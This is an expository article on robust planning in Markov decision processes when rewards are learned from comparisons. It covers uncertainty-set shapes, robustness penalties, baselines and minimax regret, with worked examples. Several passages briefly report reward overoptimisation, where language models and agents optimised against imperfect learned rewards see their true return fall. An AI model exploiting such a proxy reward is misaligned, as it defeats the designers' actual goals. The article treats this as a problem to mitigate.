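# How the shape of a reward uncertainty set changes robust policy behaviour

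## The robust policy problem and where the shape of the set enters

Robust planning under reward uncertainty is the part of sequential decision theory that deals with goals that nobody has specified exactly. A planner ordinarily starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Designers often have to estimate these numbers from data, such as people's choices between pairs of options. A cautious designer can replace the single estimate with a reward uncertainty set, which is a collection of reward functions that might each be the true one, and choose the behaviour whose worst result over that set is best.

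Two designers who start with the same reward estimate and allow the same error in each number can still get quite different behaviour if their uncertainty sets have different shapes. Depending on the shape, the robust policy may match the policy that ignores uncertainty, spread its choices across several good options, choose a safe option or imitate an existing policy.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), traces research on decision problems with uncertain parameters to the 1970s and describes the field as active since the mid-2000s. Most of this research concerns uncertain dynamics. Uncertain rewards are more tractable, as writing a policy's total reward in the right coordinates shows.

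### Planning with a known reward

A Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated decisions in a changing environment. It consists of finitely many states and actions, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. It is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$.

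A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it can draw on the whole history of states and actions so far, and it can randomise. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, so a table of probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ describes it fully. A deterministic policy never randomises. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

$$J(\pi, r) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

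where the factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so that returns and single rewards share one scale. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same convention.

The return is not concave in the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the average of two optimal policies can perform worse than either. Grand-Clément gives a small example. From the start, action 1 leads to one room and action 2 to another. In the first room only action 1 reaches the goal, and in the second only action 2 does. Always choosing action 1 therefore reaches the goal, as does always choosing action 2. The policy halfway between them chooses each action with probability 1/2 in every state and misses the goal half the time.

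The remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure,

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, and the shares sum to one. Exchanging the sum and the expectation in the return gives

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle \mu_\pi, r\rangle .$$

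The return is thus a weighted average of the rewards, and the policy affects it only through the weights. The return is linear in the reward for a fixed policy and linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed reward.

Some tables of weights are out of reach, since a policy cannot spend time in a state that it has no way of getting to. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the time that flows into it:

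$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \qquad \text{for every state } s'.$$

The right-hand side is the share of time that starts in $s'$ plus the share that arrives there by a transition. Summing these equations over all states shows that the weights sum to one. Conversely, any nonnegative $\mu$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy $\pi(a\mid s) = \mu(s,a)/\sum_b \mu(s,b)$, with an arbitrary choice in states that carry no weight. Because the constraints are linear, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope $\mathcal{Q}$, a convex body with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives its dimension as the number of states times one less than the number of actions. With two states and two actions,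 $\mathcal{Q}$ is a polygon in four-dimensional space.

Ordinary planning then becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \langle \mu, r\rangle \quad \text{subject to } \mu \ge 0 \text{ and the flow constraints.}$$

A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner, so ordinary planning never needs randomisation. For the same reason, the optimal policy can change abruptly as the reward vector turns gradually, because one corner stays best for a while and then another replaces it. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the damage from an imperfect reward begins at such a jump.

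### Rewards estimated from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to score either one. The usual way to get from such comparisons to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring option $i$ to option $j$ a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. In the form that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*,

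$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(r_i - r_j)/\beta\big)},$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets how noisy the choices are. Equal rewards give even odds. With $\beta = 1$, a difference of one unit gives a preference rate of 73%.

Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the fit uses only reward differences, the data don't determine the reward's zero level. This is harmless for ordinary planning. The occupancy measure sums to one, so adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's return.

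The errors in the differences matter more. Maximising an estimated reward favours options whose reward is overestimated as well as options that are truly good. In 19.3% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments in simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward harder first raised the true return and then lowered it. Aouad and colleagues describe the same pattern for language models optimised against a learned reward.

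### The max-min problem and the robustness penalty

Let $\hat r$ be the nominal reward, the single best estimate, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reward uncertainty set around it. A robust policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi, r) \;=\; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \langle \mu, r\rangle .$$

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return. People often describe the problem as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary, who knows the policy, then picks the least favourable reward in the set. If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true return cannot fall below its worst-case return. The designer accepts a lower nominal return for this guarantee. Liu and colleagues pose this problem for the set of rewards that keep a given correlation with an estimate. There are other ways to score a policy against a set, such as minimax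 regret, but the max-min criterion has the simplest algebra.

That algebra takes three lines. Write each reward in the set as $r = \hat r + u$, where $u$ is the error in the estimate, and let $\mathcal{U} = \{r - \hat r : r \in \mathcal{R}\}$ be the centred set of possible errors. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \langle \mu, r\rangle
&= \langle \mu, \hat r\rangle + \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \langle \mu, u\rangle \\
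&= \langle \mu, \hat r\rangle - \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \langle -\mu, u\rangle \\
&= \langle \mu, \hat r\rangle - \sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(-\mu).
\end{aligned}
$$

In convex analysis, the function $\sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(y) = \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\langle y, u\rangle$ is called the support function of $\mathcal{U}$, and it measures how far $\mathcal{U}$ extends in the direction $y$. The worst-case return is therefore the nominal return minus a robustness penalty, $\sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(-\mu)$, which depends only on the set of errors and the occupancy measure. The minus sign in $-\mu$ appears because the adversary lowers rewards where the policy spends its time. If the uncertainty set is symmetric about the nominal reward, the sign makes no difference.

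Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved a state-by-state version of the identity for sets in which reward errors can vary independently across states. The support function then takes the policy's action probabilities in each state as its argument. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, allowed errors to be linked across states. In that case the argument is the whole occupancy measure, and if the error set is a ball, the penalty is the radius times a norm of that measure. Both papers conclude that planning robustly against reward errors amounts to solving an ordinary problem with an extra term, like those practitioners already add to keep training stable or encourage exploration.

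The identity implies that scaling the error set by a factor $t$ scales every policy's penalty by $t$, whatever the set's shape. Size therefore sets the rate at which the planner trades nominal return for protection, while shape determines which policies have larger penalties. The identity also implies that only differences in penalty between policies can change the decision. For example, suppose the designer is unsure only about the zero level of the reward, so that every reward may be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, up to some limit $c$. The penalty is then $c$ for every policy, because the weights sum to one. Every policy's worst-case return is $c$ below its nominal return, so the robust policy is the nominal policy.

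Gaps and dents in the set also don't affect the penalty, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, which is the set plus all mixtures of its members. Two error sets with the same hull therefore give every policy the same penalty.

Robust policies can hedge because the worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions of $\mu$, and is therefore concave. The worst case of a mixture of two occupancy measures is never below the average of their separate worst cases, and it is higher whenever no single reward in the set is worst for both. A concave function can have its maximum on a face of the polytope or in the interior, away from any corner, so the robust planner may choose a mixture where the ordinary planner would choose a corner.

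To compute a robust policy, one maximises the guaranteed return $t$ subject to $t \le \langle \mu, r\rangle$ for every $r$ in the set, with $\mu$ in $\mathcal{Q}$. How hard this is depends on the set, and Grand-Clément considers three cases. If the set is a finite list of rewards or a polytope, the problem is again a linear program. If finitely many convex constraints describe the set, the problem is a convex program, under a mild duality condition. For other convex sets, iterative methods work if one can optimise over the set itself.

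### What holds for any compact set of rewards

Grand-Clément proves that if the planner knows the transition probabilities and the reward set is compact, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones that remember the whole past. Compact means closed and bounded, which ensures that a worst reward always exists. The proof uses the fact that the return depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure, and for every history-dependent policy, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. Gadot and colleagues had already shown the result for convex compact sets. Grand-Clément's argument does not require convexity, so it also covers a finite list of candidate rewards.

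A robust policy may, however, have to randomize. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions, and the reward is either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. A policy that takes the first action with probability $x$ has a worst-case return of $\min\{x, 1-x\}$, which is highest at $x = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac12$, so the unique robust policy takes each action with equal probability. Randomizing can be a problem in applications. Grand-Clément mentions health care, where practitioners may question why a treatment was chosen partly at random.

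The best robust policy may also depend on where the process starts, whereas in ordinary planning there is always a policy that is optimal from every starting state. A second example from the notes has two states and one unknown $t$ between 0 and 1 that affects the rewards in both. Only the immediate reward counts ($\gamma = 0$).

| State | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $1 - t$ | $-1$ |
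| $s_1$ | $0$ | $2t - 1$ |

A planner who starts in $s_1$ should take action 1 there for a certain reward of 0, since action 2 could give as little as $-1$. If the process instead starts in either state with equal probability, action 1 is still right in $s_0$, but the planner should randomise evenly in $s_1$. This gives a worst-case return of $\tfrac14$, whereas taking action 1 in both states guarantees only 0. Randomising helps because the two errors offset each other: a low $t$ lowers the reward for action 2 in $s_1$ but raises the reward in $s_0$. A planner who might start in either state can therefore take a risk in $s_1$ that a planner certain to start there should avoid. This requires a coupled set, one in which an error in one place limits the errors possible elsewhere. In a rectangular set, the errors of different states are independent, so they do not offset each other in this way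 and a single policy can again be optimal from every starting state.

Convexity brings one further result. Reverse the order of play, so that the adversary must reveal the reward before the planner chooses. The planner can only gain from this. With the two candidate rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ the gain is large, because a planner who knows the reward earns 1 and one who does not can guarantee only $\tfrac12$. For a convex compact set the gain vanishes:

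$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} J(\pi,r) = \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{\pi} J(\pi,r).$$

Gadot and colleagues and Grand-Clément both prove this result. Grand-Clément uses the standard minimax theorem, which applies because the expected return is linear in the reward and in the occupancy measure. In the two-reward example, making the set convex adds every mixture of the two candidates, including $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and no policy earns more than $\tfrac12$ under that reward.

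The equality means that a convex set always contains a hardest reward, and that the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for it. A designer can compute that reward and inspect it to check whether the set contains anything implausible. The designer must still solve the full problem, because a policy can be optimal for the hardest reward without being robust. For example, every policy is optimal for the reward $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but only the even mixture is robust.

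### Uncertain transitions, and agents that see their rewards

Almost none of this carries over to uncertain transition probabilities. The flow constraints contain $P$, so each candidate $P$ has its own polytope of occupancy measures, and there is no longer a single fixed set on which to define a penalty. The return is also nonlinear in $P$, because small changes in the transition probabilities compound from step to step.

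Memory can improve the worst-case return in this setting. Grand-Clément considers a starting state with two actions. One leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1, the other leads to a bad state that gives 0, and the process then returns to the start. The planner does not know which action is which. The best stationary policy picks each action with probability 1/2 on every visit, and its worst-case return is 0.24 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that picks at random only on the first visit, observes which state it reaches, and then always takes the action that leads to the good state guarantees 0.43. This is close to the 0.47 available to a planner who knew the right action from the start.

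Computation is also a problem, since even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard for a general convex set of transition models. An efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists widely regard as intractable. The proof in the notes reduces a known hard problem, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once, to a question about a policy's worst-case return. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) gives the clearest contrast between transition and reward uncertainty because it puts both in one model. It assumes that the parameters of at most $D$ states deviate from their nominal values and that these deviations are fixed in advance. Finding the best policy is NP-hard when transitions and rewards can both deviate, even if each state's parameters can move only along a line segment.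 But if only rewards can deviate, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, provided one can efficiently minimise a linear function over each state's own set.

When transitions are uncertain, the usual way to keep the problem tractable is to require rectangular sets. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that even then, direct robust versions of the linear program can be nonconvex, although fast exact algorithms now exist for some common rectangular shapes. When only the rewards are uncertain, the designer does not need a rectangular set for tractability and can choose the shape based on what it implies about the reward errors.

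Seeing one outcome helps a lot when the transitions are uncertain, but according to the theorem, memory does not help when the reward is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Grand-Clément explains that the theorem defines a history as a record of past states and actions, which leaves out the rewards. An agent that observes its rewards can do better by adapting. For example, it could choose its first action by tossing a fair coin, see whether that action pays 1 or 0, and then repeat it or switch to the other for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this strategy has a worst-case return of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for tossing the coin at every step.

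This holds only for sets that are not convex. If the set is convex and compact, max and min can still be exchanged for agents that see their rewards, and a stationary policy is again optimal. The mixed reward $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ shows why, since both actions always yield $\tfrac12$ under it and observing the rewards teaches the agent nothing useful. So a finite list and its convex hull pose different problems for an agent that sees the true reward, although they are equivalent for one that never does. When rewards are learned from human comparisons, the agent usually cannot see the true reward. In Aouad and colleagues' setup, for instance, the true reward is never observable, and the policy relies only on the fitted estimate. A system that kept collecting feedback after deployment would be an exception.

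### Three options, two of them uncertain

The smallest problem in which shape matters has one state and three options, A, B and C.

| Option | Estimated reward | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | none |

C might be an established fallback with a long record, and A and B might be newer options that look better on thinner evidence. With a single state, the flow constraints only require the weights to sum to one. The occupancy measure is the list of probabilities $(p_A, p_B, p_C)$, the polytope is a triangle with one option at each corner, and discounting has no effect. The nominal return is $p_A + 0.9\,p_B + 0.5\,p_C$, so the nominal policy chooses A.

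These differences in reward correspond to small differences in how often people prefer one option to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the estimates imply that people choose A over B 52% of the time and A over C, the fallback, 62% of the time. If A's reward is really 0.4, the lowest value its error allows, people choose A over C 48% of the time. A drop of 14 percentage points in that rate is therefore enough to change A from the best option to one worse than the fallback.

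Because C carries no error, the penalty depends only on the weights of A and B, and the penalty identity splits the decision in two. Let $m = p_A + p_B$ be the total weight on the uncertain options and $q$ the fraction of that weight on A. Scaling the weights scales the penalty, so the worst-case return is

$$m\,\big[\,q + 0.9(1-q) - \rho(q)\,\big] + 0.5\,(1-m),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the penalty for dividing all the weight between A and B in the proportion $q$. This is linear in $m$. Apart from ties, then, the robust policy either puts everything on C or never plays it, and it leaves C only if some division between A and B has a nominal return, less its penalty, above 0.5.

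If the set lets the rewards of A and B each fall by up to 0.6, A alone fails this test with a worst-case return of $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and B alone fails with 0.3. Only a mixture of the two can beat the fallback, C. An even mixture has a nominal return of 0.95, so it beats C exactly when its penalty is below 0.45. That penalty is the largest possible average shortfall of A and B, which the table of errors does not determine. If both rewards can be 0.6 too high at the same time, the penalty is 0.6 and the robust policy plays C. If a large error in one reward rules out a large error in the other, the penalty can be below 0.45, in which case the robust policy mixes A and B and does not play C.

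## Deciding what the set describes and how to score a policy

In the three-option example, the penalty depended on the shape of the set as well as on how wrong each reward could be. Before choosing a shape, the designer has to decide whether the set describes the rewards themselves or a few weights that generate them, and how to score a policy against the set. Either decision can change the robust policy even if every reward keeps the same range of error.

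### A table of rewards or a few weights

The most direct description gives every state-action pair its own unknown number. The alternative is to write the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a short list of numbers describing the pair and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, work with a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as hand-washing. It has 3,012 state-action pairs, but its reward has only 12 unknown parameters, which cover finishing the task, making progress, delays and the intrusiveness of prompts. For language models, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that the features usually come from a pre-trained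 network with its last layer removed.

When the reward is linear in a few weights, an error in one weight changes the reward of every state-action pair where that feature is nonzero. Reward errors are therefore usually coupled, even when the uncertainty set on the weights is a box. Let $\bar\phi(\mu) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$ be the average features of a policy, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of possible errors in the weights. The return is $\langle\theta,\bar\phi(\mu)\rangle$, so the robustness penalty is $\sigma_{\mathcal{V}}(-\bar\phi(\mu))$. Two policies with the same average features have the same penalty, even if they visit very different states.

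Suppose all the uncertainty in the three-option example comes from one weight, which may be off by up to 0.6 in either direction. If its feature equals 1 for A and B and 0 for C, the rewards of A and B rise or fall together, and the robust policy chooses C. If the feature is instead 1 for A and $-1$ for B, as it might be if A gives long answers and B short ones, any error that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount. An even mixture of A and B then has no penalty, so the robust policy chooses it and gets a worst-case return of 0.95.

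This protection depends on the feature list being complete. Suppose A and B also share a flaw that is missing from the list and makes both rewards 0.6 lower than estimated. The even mixture then earns 0.35, well below both its supposed guarantee and the 0.5 available from C. Enlarging the set of weights doesn't help, because the mixture's penalty is zero at every size. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can be arbitrarily bad.

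Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, make some allowance for such errors. Their bound on the reward error of a language model's response has a term from the last-layer weights and a constant term. They drop the constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. This is reasonable if the features cause about the same error for every response, but it doesn't protect against a flaw concentrated in the responses the policy comes to favour. A table of rewards can represent such a flaw, but it has many more unknowns.

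### What comparisons cannot reveal

Some directions in the space of rewards stay uncertain however many comparisons people make. The simplest is the constant that drops out of every reward difference. A larger family comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

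to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves, so over a whole path everything cancels except the potential of the first state. The flow constraints give the same result. Multiplying the constraint for each state by its potential and adding them up shows that, for every policy,

$$\langle \mu, F\rangle = -(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,\Phi(s),$$

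where $F$ is averaged over the next state. The right-hand side does not depend on the policy, so shaping moves every return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the special case $\Phi(s) = -c/(1-\gamma)$. Shaping accounts for as many dimensions of the reward table as there are states. The number of dimensions left over equals the dimension of the polytope of occupancy measures.

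What people compare determines how much of this the data leave open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, derive what unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons with a known noise level would reveal. Comparisons of complete trajectories from the start determine the reward of reachable transitions up to shaping with equal potential in all starting states. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, but only because they include comparing a single step with an empty trajectory. If the two fragments always have the same length, a constant added to every reward remains undetermined. Noise helps because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a reward difference, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only its sign.

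The open constant can matter in tasks that end on success or failure. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that in these tasks, two rewards that differ by a constant can produce identical preferences but have different optimal policies. The reward after the task ends is fixed at zero, so the constant applies only until then, and some policies take longer to end the task than others. If the uncertainty set allows a very negative constant, the robust policy ends the task as soon as it can.

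The distance between two reward tables can therefore be a poor guide to how differently they make an agent behave. Adding 10 to every reward in the three-option example moves the table by about 17 in Euclidean distance without changing any decision, while swapping the rewards of A and B moves it by only 0.14 but changes the best option. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that scale causes the same problem, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

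Their remedy is to remove shaping and other changes that do not affect returns, rescale what remains and only then measure the distance. The worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, relative to the range of achievable returns, is low if and only if this distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards, one such measure correlated with the actual loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. Correlation, which Liu, Sun and Zheng use to define their reward set, also ignores the level and scale of a reward. How best to optimise a reward known to lie within a given distance of the true one is a separate problem, which *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists among its research questions.

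If all occupancy measures have the same total, uncertainty about the constant in the reward adds the same amount to every policy's penalty, so any finite amount of it leaves the max-min choice of policy unchanged. With no limit on the constant, every policy's worst-case return is minus infinity, but differences in return between policies remain finite because the constant cancels, which is a good reason to score policies by differences.

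### Scoring against a baseline

The simplest such score is the worst-case gain over a fixed baseline policy with occupancy measure $\mu_0$:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \langle \mu-\mu_0,\, r\rangle \;=\; \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \big\{\langle \mu-\mu_0,\hat r\rangle - \sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(\mu_0-\mu)\big\}.$$

The worst-case gain over a baseline takes no more computation than the worst-case return, since it only subtracts a fixed vector from $\mu$. If the set is a polytope, the problem is still a linear program. Constants and shaping terms in the reward cancel in the subtraction. The baseline's gain over itself is zero under every reward, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. If the set contains the true reward, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

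The score also favours keeping the baseline policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves this for choosing treatments when, because of hidden factors, each treatment's effect is known only to lie within an interval. Whenever that interval contains zero, the best rule keeps the baseline decision. In general, if the baseline is already the nominal policy, no alternative has a positive nominal gain and the penalty can only lower its score, so the policy never changes.

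A baseline changes how the robust policy behaves as the uncertainty set grows. If an ellipsoidal set is a ball of radius $\kappa$, the penalty without a baseline is $\kappa\lVert\mu\rVert_2$. As $\kappa$ grows, the nominal reward matters less, and the policy's occupancy measure approaches the achievable one with the smallest norm, which spreads visits as evenly as the environment allows. With a baseline $\mu_0$, the penalty is $\kappa\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert_2$, and the policy stays exactly at $\mu_0$ whenever $\kappa$ is at least the length of the nominal reward vector after subtracting its mean. For reward estimates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, that length is 0.37.

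The three-option example has no uncertainty about C, so the ball becomes an ellipse of radius one in the independent errors of A and B, $(u_A/0.6)^2 + (u_B/0.6)^2 \le 1$. With B as the baseline, moving a share $p$ of the weight from B to A adds $0.1p$ to the nominal return but has a penalty of $0.6\sqrt{2}\,p \approx 0.85p$. Moving to C lowers the nominal return and also has a penalty. The best choice is therefore to stay at B, and moving to A becomes worthwhile only if the radius falls below about 0.12.

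Errors that A and B share have the opposite effect. If both rewards are always off by the same amount, A is better than B by 0.1 under every reward in the set, so a planner with B as the baseline switches to A, while a planner maximizing worst-case return chooses C. Which choice is preferable depends on whether the designer is content to keep B. B's worst-case return is only 0.3, and a guarantee relative to B does not rule out a return that low.

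When training language models, Zhang and colleagues use an ellipsoid over last-layer weights as the uncertainty set. To keep the method from becoming too pessimistic, they subtract a baseline, the average reward of reference responses (such as answers that people rated well), from the policy's reward. The penalty then depends on how far the policy's average features are from those of the references. Without the baseline, it would depend on the policy's distance from the zero vector, which need not correspond to any sensible behaviour. According to the paper, the references guide the policy well if their average true reward is positive, but this is hard to check because comparisons between responses may not determine which reward counts as zero.

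Designers can also introduce a baseline without meaning to. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero so that the data determine them uniquely. If each option has its own weight, this centres the rewards, which doesn't change an ordinary planner's choice. But centring each reward in an uncertainty set separately subtracts a different constant from each, and this can change which reward is worst. For example, if two actions can each have any reward from 0 to 1, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Centring each candidate reward makes the even mixture of the two actions the unique robust policy, while subtracting the second action's reward from both makes the second action the robust choice. Using the even mixture or the second action as an explicit baseline would give the same results.

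Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by removing only shaping terms that leave the return unchanged. They prove that replacing each reward in the set with a standard representative then preserves every policy's worst-case return. This helps the search for the worst reward, because sampling noise otherwise makes the adversary drift in directions that have no effect on the return. Across eight simulated control tasks and games, their method raised the average return by 18% with one robust training objective and by 39% with another. In a walking task, performance got steadily worse as they added the removed shaping term back.

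### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage's work in the 1950s, replaces the fixed baseline with the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be true. The regret of a policy under a reward is the return it gives up by not being optimal for that reward, and the planner minimises the largest regret over the set:

$$\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big[\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{Q}}\langle \nu, r\rangle - \langle\mu, r\rangle\Big].$$

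Constants and shaping also cancel in regret. A reward under which every policy does badly produces little regret, although it can determine the worst-case return. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) prefer regret for this reason and consider the worst-case return too conservative.

The three scores give different results in the three-option example. Suppose the rewards of A and B can vary independently within 0.6 of their estimates, so A's reward lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and B's between 0.3 and 1.5.

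| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case gain over B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.10 |
| 54% A, 46% B | 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

The worst-case return selects C, the gain over B selects B, and minimax regret selects the mixture of A and B. Let $p$ be the weight on A and $1-p$ the weight on B. If A is at its best and B at its worst, the regret is $(1-p)(1.6-0.3) = 1.3(1-p)$. In the opposite case it is $p(1.5-0.4) = 1.1p$. The two are equal at $p = 13/24$, or 54%, where both are about 0.60, and moving any weight to C increases the larger one. Always playing C has a regret of up to 1.1, because A could return 1.6 while C returns 0.5. The mixture roughly halves that regret, but it guarantees a return of only 0.35 instead of 0.5. Minimax regret is therefore unsuitable when a return below 0.5 would be a disaster.

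Regret is also much harder to compute. For a fixed policy, finding the worst-case return means minimising a linear function of the reward, while finding the maximum regret means maximising a convex one. That maximum can be at any corner of the set, and a box over $n$ rewards has $2^n$ corners. Regan and Boutilier cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier's method starts with a few pairs, each a reward and a competing policy, and finds the policy with the least regret against them. It then searches for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until no pair makes the regret larger.

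The slow step is searching for the worst pair of reward and competing policy. A list of nondominated policies, which are optimal for at least one reward in the set, speeds up the search because only these policies can be the worst competitor. Solving one small linear program for each policy on the list finds the worst pair. On small random problems, this was roughly ten times faster than an earlier method.

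The length of that list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. In random problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 2 nondominated policies with two parameters and 6,116 with eight. The average time to find them rose from about one second to 22 hours. With a reward based on two attributes, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. Minimax regret is therefore far more practical with a few unknown weights than with a full table of unknown rewards. An incomplete list can also be enough. In problems with 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%, and each solution then took under 0.4 seconds on average. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) later gave a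 dynamic-programming method for reaching a goal at the lowest cost, which is exact when the uncertainties are independent.

Regan and Boutilier accept this drawback because the maximum regret bounds how much a designer can gain by asking people more questions. If the maximum regret is 0.1, no further information about the reward can improve the return by more than 0.1. They proposed this use in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009. Their method is to ask whether a particular reward is at least some value, and each answer removes part of the set. They choose the reward whose remaining range is widest, after weighting by how often the current policy collects it, and ask about the midpoint of that range. Comparisons can also shrink a set. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini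 have a tutor compare sequences of rewards. They show that the reward functions consistent with the tutor's preferences form a polytope.

In the dementia-care model, Regan and Boutilier needed about 60 questions to find the optimal policy, or five for each unknown parameter. On average, twelve questions cut their upper bound on regret to 20% of its starting value. Both results relied on updating the list of nondominated policies during the ten seconds they allowed for each answer. With a fixed list, which held less than 5% of all nondominated policies, the bound stalled at about 18% after 40 questions. They also report that, in their earlier experiments, choosing questions by regret worked much better than choosing them by worst-case return.

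A designer who cannot collect more comparisons gets none of this benefit but still has to do the computation. If there is a baseline worth keeping, the worst-case gain over it removes constants and shaping with less computation. Otherwise, the worst-case return is the natural choice, and the designer has to make sure that uncertainty about the reward's zero level affects all policies equally.

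## Box sets: a separate interval for each reward

When a designer scores policies by worst-case return, the easiest shape to plan with is a box set. It gives each reward its own interval and puts no limit on how the errors combine. The designer supplies an estimate $\hat r(s,a)$ and a margin of error $\alpha(s,a)$ for every state-action pair, perhaps based on how many comparisons involved it:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : |r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| \le \alpha(s,a) \ \text{for every } (s,a) \,\}.$$

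### Planning with the lower bounds

Occupancy weights are never negative, so lowering a reward never raises a policy's return. The worst reward in the box therefore puts every pair at the bottom of its interval, whatever the policy:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \langle \mu, r\rangle = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a) - \alpha(s,a)\big].$$

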